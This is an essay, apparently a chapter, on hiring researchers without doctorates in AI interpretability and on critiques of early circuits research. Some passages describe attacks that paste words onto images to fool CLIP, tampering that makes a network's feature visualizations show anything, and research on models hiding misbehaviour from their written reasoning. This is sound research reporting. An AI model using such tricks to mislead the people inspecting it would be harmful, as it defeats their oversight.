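If writing becomes less informative, contacts may matter even more. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online publication, argues that personal recommendations will keep their value in the AI era, even if AI helps write them. Someone who recommends a mediocre candidate damages their own reputation, so employers have reason to trust recommendations. This is probably true, but it does not help a candidate who knows nobody an employer would trust.

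Trials also have a fairness problem. In the research that Sackett and colleagues summarize, white people scored on average 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black people on work samples, but only 0.23 higher in structured interviews. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy also stress that interviews have this advantage over most other good predictors. An employer that drops degree requirements and relies entirely on a trial could therefore exclude some of the people it hoped to reach. It would do better to give the interview substantial weight and to check that the trial doesn't reward knowledge the job doesn't need.

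Considering public work is fairer than requiring a degree if the employer also accepts other evidence of ability. An employer that requires an article is still requiring a credential, one that takes less work than a doctorate but that nobody will pay the candidate to get. It could instead offer everyone without an article a short paid exercise. In the invented example, 894 people have no strong article after AI help arrives, and 12 of them are suitable. A one-hour exercise that passed 60% of suitable people and 5% of the others would leave about 51 people, of whom 14% would be suitable. That would be a better group to invite to a trial than the 106 people with articles.

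## Whether later interpretability teams hired the same way

Seven employees of the Clarity team published in the Circuits thread, and at least four of them had no machine-learning doctorate. Interpretability has grown a great deal since then, and Chris Olah built a second, larger team at Anthropic. People who ask whether this kind of hiring "scaled" may want to know whether later teams hired more people without such doctorates, whether these people still fill as large a share of the jobs, or whether someone unknown to a team can now count on an established route from a published article to a job offer.

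Whether a later team hired the same way can depend on whether we compare the number of researchers without machine-learning doctorates, their share of the team, or how they were recruited. A team that goes from two such researchers out of four to ten out of fifty has five times as many, but their share has fallen from 50% to 20%. If the manager already knew all ten, people the manager doesn't know still have no way to join without the doctorate.

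### How much the field grew

In April 2024, Olah and four colleagues used Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes, to announce open roles. Their team had 17 people and had hired 10 during 2023. They estimated that the field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, about a third of them on their team, and they expected the team to keep growing substantially into 2025.

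The evidence for later years is rougher. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering. The page has no date, but it lists a post from December 1, 2025, so the estimate probably dates from that month or later. *Other interpretability*, from the same survey, adds 30 to 60. The total of 130 to 260 is roughly two and a half to five times the 2024 figure. Different people made the 2024 estimate and the later ones, and they may have drawn the field's borders differently, so the true growth could lie outside this range.

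The field gained somewhere between 80 and 210 full-time positions, so the number of people hired without machine-learning doctorates very likely rose. If only one in ten positions went to such a person, that would be 8 to 21 people, more than the whole Clarity team.

### Counting authors at Anthropic

Author lists were a fairly good guide to who worked on the Clarity team, but they are much less reliable for Anthropic, as the table shows with one major interpretability paper from each year. The 2023 paper is *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Bricken, a researcher on Anthropic's team, gives its full author list on a personal website. The others are *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

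| Year | Paper | Authors | Authors who had written for the Circuits thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | 24 | Olah, Carter |
| 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 26 | Olah, Carter |
| 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | 27 | Olah, Carter |
| 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations* | 16 | None |

The 2024 paper came out a month after the team said it had 17 members. Unless several people joined in that month, at least nine of the 26 authors worked elsewhere in the company or had left the team. Counting all 26 authors' degrees would therefore partly measure how Anthropic hired for other departments.

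The shorter author list in 2026 does not mean that the team shrank. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) also had 16 authors. Only seven people signed both papers, so together they had 25 different authors. Joshua Batson is the only person on all four lists in the table.

The lists contain too many people to grade them all reliably, so the table below covers only the five people who signed the April 2024 hiring notice and the five core contributors to *Towards Monosemanticity*. Batson and Adam Jermyn are in both groups, so the sample has eight people. The grades describe their education when they joined Anthropic.

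| Person | Grade | Earlier training or work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | No degree | Google Brain, OpenAI |
| Trenton Bricken | Degree, no doctorate | Partway through a doctorate at Harvard |
| Joshua Batson | Doctorate in another field | Mathematics |
| Adam Jermyn | Doctorate in another field | Astrophysics |
| Tom Henighan | Doctorate in another field | Physics |
| Shan Carter | Unknown | Newspaper graphics, Google, OpenAI |
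| Adly Templeton | Unknown | Unknown |
| Brian Chen | Unknown | Unknown |

At least five of the eight had no machine-learning doctorate, compared with at least four of seven on the Clarity team. On this evidence, the share did not fall. But three of the five had doctorates in mathematics or physics, while Gabriel Goh was the only person on the Clarity team with a documented doctorate in any field.

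Batson, for example, trained in pure mathematics and worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute. The host gave this background when introducing Batson's Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Hiring someone with this research experience is much less risky than hiring someone with no research training.

Bricken was also close to having a doctorate. The company hired Bricken before the degree was finished, and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reported research done there, later became the fourth chapter of Bricken's dissertation. Leike had mentioned in 2018 that laboratories sometimes hired people halfway through a doctorate, and Bricken fits that older pattern better than Olah's.

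Between two and five of the eight had no doctorate in any subject, compared with three to six of the seven on the Clarity team. Because these ranges overlap, it is only a reasonable guess that the share without a doctorate fell. The sample also over-represents senior people, who had more time to earn degrees, though the only person in it without a degree is Olah, who helped start the company.

### Neel Nanda's career

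Neel Nanda, the best-known later example of a researcher without a doctorate, leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and then worked with Olah at Anthropic. After leaving Anthropic, he did independent research and published tutorials, lists of open problems and TransformerLens, a free software library for looking inside language models. He joined the DeepMind team as an ordinary member and took over when its leader stepped down, although he had never managed people.

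Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he owed his success mostly to luck, and also to having entered a tiny field early. Early entry did help, because in a field of a few dozen people, one person can write the standard tutorial and software, and almost everyone will come across both. Somebody who writes an equally good tutorial now has to compete with Nanda's. Luck mattered too, since a leader is less likely to step down just after a capable newcomer arrives than it seems in hindsight.

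His public work came before the DeepMind job and was directly relevant to it, so it is better evidence than Nick Cammarata's teaching tool or Chelsea Voss's blog. However, he had also spent time on a leading team under the field's most experienced researcher. As with Olah's apprenticeship under Michael Nielsen, it is hard to say how much of his later success came from publishing and how much from training.

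Nanda kept publishing in the same style. Anthropic's team invited outside researchers to comment on *Towards Monosemanticity*, an idea it took from Distill and the Circuits thread. Nanda repeated the main experiment on another small language model and found that the core results seemed to hold. He also released two trained networks and a tutorial so others could try it. Readers could learn from this how he checked a surprising result, including one pattern he admitted he had failed to interpret.

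Nanda is one of the people hired with few formal credentials, and he went on to run a major team. His case is weak evidence that others could follow the same route, because he thinks his success owed much to timing and luck. The success of about one in seven of the people he has mentored is better evidence, but they had his supervision as well as any work they published.

The later teams, like the earlier ones, are not entirely independent employers. For example, Callum McDougall co-wrote both Anthropic's 2024 paper and a December 2025 post by eight researchers about the DeepMind team's plans.

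### What laboratories ask for now

Formal requirements for machine-learning degrees have loosened. In a posting for an interpretability researcher, OpenAI accepts research experience in place of a doctorate. Anthropic goes further in its Residency, a paid programme of six weeks to six months for people moving into AI research, including but not limited to interpretability. For applications that closed on November 22, 2026, Anthropic said "Background in machine learning is not required" and noted that many senior researchers, including its own, began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

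But the Residency is looking for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers, who are several promotions above entry level. Anthropic pays residents at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, which comes to about $40,000 for six weeks at the lower rate and $250,000 for six months at the higher rate. Each resident also gets a mentor, a computing budget and time to study.

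The Residency replaces the requirement that candidates know machine learning with a demanding requirement for leadership experience. Few members of the early teams would have qualified when they started. Olah was about 21 when he became an intern at Google, and Goh had just finished a doctorate. Carter, who had already had a career in newspaper graphics, might have had a chance as an experienced engineer.

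Anthropic's other hiring has moved the same way. Using the company's own records, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. According to figures from their full report, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors had fallen since early 2025 from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

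Anthropic tripled in size over roughly the same period. If its technical departments did too, then for every 100 technical staff at the start, 21 of them junior, there would now be 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third. This does not directly measure the hiring of people with few credentials, since a junior employee may have a machine-learning doctorate and a senior one may have left school at 18. But it does suggest that a young person with one good article and no job history faces more competition from experienced people.

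Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field and the ability to implement things. This should help people from other fields, but judgement is hard to assess from a finished article, so managers who want it may give more weight to a long career than to a blog.

A job advertisement also reveals little about who gets the job. A company can write "or research experience" and still choose a candidate with a doctorate every time, perhaps because those candidates are better. It can also ask for a doctorate and make an exception for someone a manager knows. An outsider would need to know the education of every applicant and every hire to tell how the company chooses. Without that information, looser wording shows only that people without doctorates may apply.

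### From public work to a job offer

Public work is still common in interpretability, but more of it now comes out of training programmes. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, new researchers work on projects with the company's staff. For example, Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, led an attempt to improve the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues had introduced earlier that year (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*).

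The Jacobian lens estimates which words a language model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Partway through the model, its activity at each token is a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to each number would affect the model's final layer, at that token and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 sample texts, which gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then read a layer's activity with

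softmax(W · norm(J h))

J h estimates how the activity will affect the final layer, and norm rescales the result. W is the model's own table for turning final activity into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done" along the way, although neither word was in the request or the answer.

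The average gives every position in the sample texts equal weight, even though some are very noisy. Ayonrinde's version sorts the activity into clusters, makes a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give them. In practice it mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In tests it more reliably found the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code, the finished lenses and an interactive demonstration.

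Ayonrinde's project is excellent public work to show an employer, because it solves a definite problem and anyone can try the result. But he did it inside a programme that had already selected him, with the leader of the original research as co-author. Distill's founders had hoped that people would publish first and institutions would notice them afterwards. Another fellows' project, on summarizing a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation, appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that June with two co-authors and an editor.

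A fellow who produces something like this has a much stronger case for a permanent job than an applicant the company knows only from an article, because the company has also seen the fellow's failed attempts. The program lets Anthropic try out researchers before hiring them permanently, as Google did with Olah during his internship, and it has a fixed end and a group of candidates to compare. Anthropic says it wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, there or elsewhere, but it does not promise them jobs.

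Some direct offers still seem to follow public work, and two clear recent examples come from outside interpretability. Keller Jordan published Muon, a faster method for adjusting a network's weights during training, in a blog post in December 2024 and joined OpenAI at about the same time. Yuchen Jin, who also worked on Muon, later said the post got Jordan the job. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who had built OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Steinberger had already founded and run a software company, so OpenAI could judge him on much more than OpenClaw.

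Other people could check Muon by training a small model and timing it, and thousands could install OpenClaw. Interpretability articles rarely come with such a simple test. A hiring manager has to read one closely and decide whether its explanation is right, which takes an expert's time. This may be why the route from an article to an offer looks more convincing in other parts of AI, though two cases are too few to establish it.

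The repeatable route today is therefore to use public work to get into a supervised programme and then earn a job offer there. This route is open to people without machine-learning doctorates, but it depends on a selection committee and a limited number of mentors, which people publishing on personal websites had hoped to avoid.

### Why hiring changed

Olah led both the Clarity team and the early Anthropic team, and in 2021 he still thought that many institutions cared more about results than degrees. The Anthropic team therefore probably hired more physicists and mathematicians because the work had changed, rather than because Olah had changed his mind about degrees.

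InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. At five minutes each, one person could look at all of them in about 830 hours, or less than half a working year. By 2024 Anthropic was studying language models, whose individual neurons are often hard to interpret, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a small selection of patterns, called features, out of a very large stock. It adjusts itself to reduce

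‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ| ‖dᵢ‖

x is the real activity and x′ is the rebuilt version, so the first part measures the error. The second part multiplies the strength fᵢ of each feature by the length of its pattern dᵢ, then adds up the results. A larger λ increases the penalty for using features, so the network uses fewer of them.

In the April 2024 notes, Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported this trade-off in a small one-layer language model. Fewer features are easier for a person to read, but they reconstruct the model's activity less accurately. With λ at 2, the autoencoder used about 100 features at a time and recovered 98% of the predictive performance that depended on the activity it was reconstructing. With λ at 10, it used about 20 features and recovered 91%.

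Each of these autoencoders had 131,072 features. Looking at each feature for five minutes would take a person about six years. Training used about 819 million examples, in 200,000 steps of 4,096, compared with the million photographs used to make the activation atlas. Conerly and colleagues had also trained autoencoders with several million features. For a layer with 10,000 numbers, an autoencoder with a million features needs two tables of 10 billion weights each.

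A good illustrator with a laptop can't train large autoencoders alone, because someone has to spread the training over many processors, notice when it goes wrong, and predict how large the next autoencoder should be. People from physics and software engineering have often done similar work on large experiments or systems. Model size is the explanation that best fits the timing, because the people in the sample were already on the team in 2023.

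The team's growth led it to specialize. By April 2024 it had separate groups for dictionary learning (the work with autoencoders), for circuits and for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. It was also setting up a smaller group, with the people who train Anthropic's main models, to design models that would be easier to interpret. On a team of seven, Cammarata could design figures, write text, build software and do much of the research. A larger team can give each of those jobs to a specialist, so it may have a less obvious place for a candidate whose strength is an unusual mix of skills.

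Later papers show no drop in the need for people who make visualizations. Brian Chen built the interface for exploring features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with help from Carter, and Adam Pearce and Wes Gurnee built the interactive tools behind the Jacobian lens. Pearce had made graphics at *The New York Times* and worked at Google before Anthropic, much as Carter had. Gurnee also conceived the lens with Jack Lindsey and led its development, combining research and visualization skills as Carter had on the atlas.

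Figures drawn by hand for a single article have become less common. Gurnee and colleagues used their visualization throughout the research and then prepared a version for readers. Employers should therefore look for candidates who can build tools that other researchers will use every day. A portfolio of beautiful diagrams is only partial evidence of that ability.

The number of applicants probably rose too, and AI-written applications make them harder to tell apart. If 1,000 people apply and an expert spends an hour on each person's work, the reading takes more than half a working year, so a busy manager would be more likely to screen by degree or past employer. But the teams have not published how many people applied to them in 2020 and in 2026, so the size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated requirements have not moved towards machine-learning doctorates.

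Training programmes are partly a response to the same pressure, and they also change who applies for permanent jobs. Once a laboratory can choose among people who have spent months on its own problems, an outsider with a good article has to beat candidates the staff already know. The article has become a way into the programme, where selectors weigh it against references and work history.

AI is the newest reason for hiring more experienced people. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, interactive AI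 agents worked six times as many hours at Anthropic as employees did.

AI agents now take over the small tasks that newcomers used to learn on. The Circuits thread offered outsiders a small project, such as studying one family of neurons, and a laboratory could once give a new engineer something similar. If an agent can do that project overnight, the laboratory has to decide whether to pay a person to do it more slowly as training, for example through a fellowship. But this change cannot explain the rosters of 2023, because Anthropic's postings for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025.

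The leading teams have also changed what they work on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote that they had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering at DeepMind. They now try to solve problems directly on the way to safe AI and to measure progress by experiment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His team now looks for misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and investigates why models misbehave.

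A team with such deadlines can less easily let someone spend two years learning on the job, as Olah did at Google. But work with a measurable result is easier to judge from outside, which could help unknown candidates. Someone who builds a detector that catches misbehaviour other methods miss can show that it works, as Jordan could with Muon. Lindsey also lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among his team's growing needs, so people who can explain difficult research still have something to offer, though they will probably have to show that they can do the investigation as well.

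## What critics and results say about the research

Whether it was wise to hire people without doctorates depends partly on how good their research was. The early teams published two results in enough detail to judge. Nick Cammarata, who probably has no degree, led a study of neurons that detect curves. Gabriel Goh, who has a doctorate in optimization, led a study of neurons that respond to both pictures and words.

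### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. They claimed that these neurons respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that often appears alongside curves. They also claimed that the neurons still respond when a curve's size or colour changes, have no important second function, and together cover every orientation.

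They studied one of the ten most closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image had excited the neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always had the right kind of curve, but strong firing was rare. To allow for this, the team multiplied each level of firing, x, by how often it occurred:

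x · p(x)

This measure multiplies each firing strength by how often the neuron fires at that strength. A neuron that fires at strength 10 in 1% of cases and at strength 1 in 8% gets 0.10 from the rare strong firing and 0.08 from the common weak firing. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and supported this with pictures that revealed faint curves Cammarata had missed. This evidence is weaker than the blind sorting because the team made the pictures with feature visualization, the method that critics doubt.

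The team also drew artificial curves, some of which excited neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average. But barely visible changes to a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations, and the team called the detectors "fragile and non-robust". They gave no figure for the share of all curves that the neuron detects, because labelling errors would have obscured it.

The follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, supported the explanation with detectors built by hand, though the same team did that work. Olah and colleagues had also seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called their evidence that the same features form in different networks "anecdotal".

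Stephen Casper's praise for the curve study is more convincing because he is also a critic of such work. He wrote a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP in 2023 while a doctoral student at MIT. Casper thought the study was so thorough that it left little doubt about how the neurons worked, but he also thought that detecting curves was a very simple task and that such work took too much expert effort to scale.

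The team had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. At three months per ten neurons, studying all 10,000 in InceptionV1 would take 250 years. Cammarata and colleagues replied that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that most families of neurons would not need such close study.

### Multimodal neurons

In 2005 neuroscientists described a human neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text from the internet. One responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider".

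They checked 50 neurons from one layer and judged 38 of them interpretable. Nine responded to several unrelated things, and three made no sense to them. The interpretable share was therefore 76%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the luck of which neurons they picked. Someone with a stricter idea of "interpretable" might have counted far fewer.

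The best test was an attempt to fool the model. Chelsea Voss investigated whether writing the right word on a picture changes how the model classifies it, as it should if the model's neurons respond to words as they do to objects. In the automated version, the team pasted a word eight times onto each of 1,000 photographs, changing about 7% or 8% of the pixels. The table gives four results from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

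| Text added | Intended wrong answer | How the team found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Studying neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Studying neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Studying neurons | 36.4% |

The team found "$$$" because a neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to dollar signs. A search through category names would not have produced it, although that simpler method did find other text that worked well. The general idea came partly from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. He had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks.

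*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but that the team had found no San Francisco neuron. The team suspected that the model stored this information across many neurons. Later work with sparse autoencoders took up this problem, and changed the emphasis on single neurons more than the underlying theory, since *Zoom In* had already defined a feature as a combination of neurons.

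### Testing the pictures on people

Both studies relied on feature visualization, which *Zoom In* had presented as evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. Researchers at the University of Tübingen tested whether the pictures help people predict this.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. They showed each participant pictures of what excited a group of InceptionV1 neurons most and least. Some pictures came from Olah's method, and others were ordinary photographs that had produced extreme responses. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would excite the group strongly.

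In the first experiment, people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. They were also slower and less confident with the feature visualizations. Without any pictures to guide them, they did little better than chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

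This experiment did not test an existing argument for feature visualization. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain the rest of the dog's face, so they may not reveal which part the neuron responds to. An artificial picture should show only that part.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly excited a group of neurons and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in that part's average colour. People had to say which copy would excite the neurons more. The team recruited 323 people online, and its two first authors also did the task.

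| Pictures shown as a guide | Correct in the 2020 task | Correct in the 2021 task |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives (2021 only) | 92% | 66% to 67% |

Feature visualizations helped only a little. On the 18 main questions, they would raise the average score from about 11 correct answers to 12. They had no clear advantage over the alternatives, even though the task was about causes.

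Defenders can reply that nobody meant people to use feature visualizations alone. One reader of Casper's posts argued that they reveal details which photographs leave ambiguous. Casper agreed that they could usefully supplement photographs, but still wanted better tests. Zimmermann and colleagues had tried combining five photographs with four feature visualizations, and the mixture did no better than either kind alone. This result weakens the defence, although the task only required a choice between two images. A researcher may use a picture to form a hypothesis and then test it in other ways, as Cammarata did with curves.

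*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposed a method for making better pictures and compared it with Olah's in a similar experiment with 191 people. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can add a circuit that makes its feature visualizations show anything, such as the Mona Lisa, without reducing its accuracy. This rules out relying on the pictures to inspect a network that someone may have tampered with, though it does not mean that the pictures are misleading for ordinary networks. Olah's team had never recommended using the pictures for such inspections, and in 2017 had warned that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

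### Choosing the best examples

Casper complained more broadly that these researchers built arguments around their most attractive examples. He compared the clear pictures at the top of *Feature Visualization* with much murkier ones from OpenAI's Microscope, which he considered typical. The murky ones came from a different network, Inception-v4, so the comparison is not quite fair. He could make it only because the Clarity team had published pictures of every neuron.

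Borowski and colleagues tested the same worry and found little sign of it. Participants did slightly better with groups of neurons that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Casper's objection to how researchers choose circuits is harder to answer. If one neuron in 1,000 appears to have a neat explanation by chance, a researcher who looks through 10,000 will find about ten, and an article about those ten will look convincing. Casper wanted researchers to explain how they chose their examples and to account for how many they had looked at.

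Olah and colleagues had defended qualitative research in *Zoom In*. They knew that some machine-learning researchers wanted benchmarks and that specialists in human–computer interaction might prefer user studies. They proposed to work like biologists instead, making falsifiable claims about small parts of a network. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They pointed out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative and began with Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope.

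The comparison with Hooke is a good defence of studies that make such predictions, but a much weaker defence of an article that offers only pictures and a plausible story. Casper himself suggested judging interpretability by whether it helps people predict a system's behaviour on new inputs, control the system, or replace it with something simpler. The attacks on CLIP pass the prediction test, and the hand-built curve detectors partly pass the replacement test.

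### Old ideas under new names

Critics also accused this community of ignoring earlier research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, traced the problem to a move from images to language. Researchers in language processing had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, by 2018. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe considered the circuits approach new and important in image research. But in 2021, several of its leaders, who had moved to Anthropic, applied it to language models, where others were already pursuing similar goals.

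The critics' clearest example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see what changes. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda credited a 2022 paper with the method, but two other groups had used it in 2020. He also classed the method as mechanistic and the 2022 paper as not mechanistic. Sparse autoencoders, which caused great excitement in 2023, resembled work that language researchers had been publishing since 2018.

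Other researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a simple model used to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Tim Davidson wrote of watching the community "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies", which Olah had blogged about in 2014. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics".

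These posts show that specialists were annoyed, and the activation patching example shows that they sometimes had reason to be. Neither measures how often mechanistic papers missed earlier work compared with other papers. The older work that Saphra and Wiegreffe wanted people to read includes Saphra's own publications, though they spoke generously of the energy and money that the newcomers had brought.

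Mechanistic researchers and academics neglected each other's work. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many academics did not know the research existed. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing it because they feared it would help make AI more powerful. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in slides for a talk on their paper that mechanistic researchers still rarely attended language-processing conferences "despite outreach".

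Casper made a similar accusation about research on *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and *superposition*, in which a network spreads one feature over neurons that mainly do something else. Commenting as scasper, he wrote that safety researchers' work on these ideas had caused "generational confusion and insularity". He accepted that redescribing an old idea can be productive, but did not think this justified groups duplicating each other's work.

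The Clarity team has a good defence on this point. *Zoom In* describes untangling polysemantic neurons as essentially a problem researchers already studied as "disentangling representations". It also acknowledges that others had suggested versions of its claims about features and similarities between networks. Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected are about later work on language models by a much larger group of people.

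### The case against journals

Conference reviewers might have pointed out some of the missing references. Distill's editors accepted that journal review can keep out errors, save readers' time, help junior researchers and make groups at different institutions respond to each other's criticism. They doubted that it did these things well enough to justify the work. Thousands of papers interest only a handful of people, the same people a journal would ask to review them. The editors thought reviewers should concentrate on important or disputed papers. When Distill published discussions of such papers, reviewers put in far more effort because they expected people to read what they wrote.

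The editors also argued that authors get faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues before they publish. This is probably true of mistakes in a diagram or an experiment. But authors tend to choose readers who have read the same things they have. If none of them knows the older literature, nobody will notice that it is missing from the paper.

The history of feature visualization gives each side some support. Distill published the main article in 2017 without an experiment on whether the pictures helped people, so publication in a journal did not guarantee that anyone would demand one. Outsiders ran one three years later and thanked Olah for answering their questions on Distill's Slack. Open methods made their criticism possible, but many researchers had relied on the pictures in the meantime. Mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun publishing at major machine-learning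 conferences by 2023, but language researchers continued to complain about missing references.

### Adoption by university groups

University researchers have nevertheless taken up much of this work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Its authors include people at Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne, as well as Casper, a leading critic who thus helped set the field's agenda. *Neuron Interpretation*, a guide by the university group Bau Lab, explains Goh's paper alongside the 2005 study of human neurons, though it cautiously says that both sets of authors "claim to have found" such neurons.

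Adoption does not prove that the early results were right. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that academics had other reasons to call their work mechanistic, because the label attracted students and because charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. A long paper about open problems also shows how much remains unsolved.

Some of the best-known supporters of circuits research have given up the original goal of explaining a whole network. In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that he saw mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a "high chance of medium big deal". His team announced its change of direction five months later.

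### Whether missing doctorates were to blame

Doctoral training should help with at least one of these faults, since students normally have to learn a field's literature before claiming to add to it. But university researchers have made comparable mistakes. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a wave of academic papers that used probes without proper comparisons. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. Academics also had to correct each other about saliency maps and about how much a model's attention reveals.

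Critics have also accused researchers with doctorates of neglecting the literature. Hendrycks, one of those Belinkov criticized, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. Two of the core contributors to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, also had doctorates. Nanda, who credited the wrong paper with activation patching, has no doctorate. These cases are too few to compare error rates, but a doctorate clearly did not prevent the problem.

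The two studies of neurons don't show a clear difference between researchers with and without doctorates either. The curve study, led by Cammarata, who has no documented degree, was at least as careful as the multimodal study, led by Goh, who has a doctorate. But the same people worked on both. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the multimodal study, using a method from the curve study, and Goh helped with the curve study.

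The same faults have several other possible explanations. The field was new and had few agreed standards. Google and OpenAI paid the early researchers, who did not need conference papers to win grants or keep their jobs. They published in places where specialists in language were unlikely to review their work. Many later researchers also came from outside machine learning because they were worried about AI, and they learned the subject from guides whose reading lists went back only to 2021 or 2022. A useful comparison would need people with and without doctorates who worked on the same subject, for the same kind of employer, and published in the same places.

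The skill most obviously missing was running experiments with human participants, which a machine-learning doctorate might not have taught. Testing whether feature visualizations helped people required designing a fair task, recruiting participants and catching those who were not paying attention. An interpretability team whose members all had machine-learning doctorates could also have overlooked this experiment. The Tübingen team included Thomas Wallis, who had moved to a psychology institute by the time of the second experiment.
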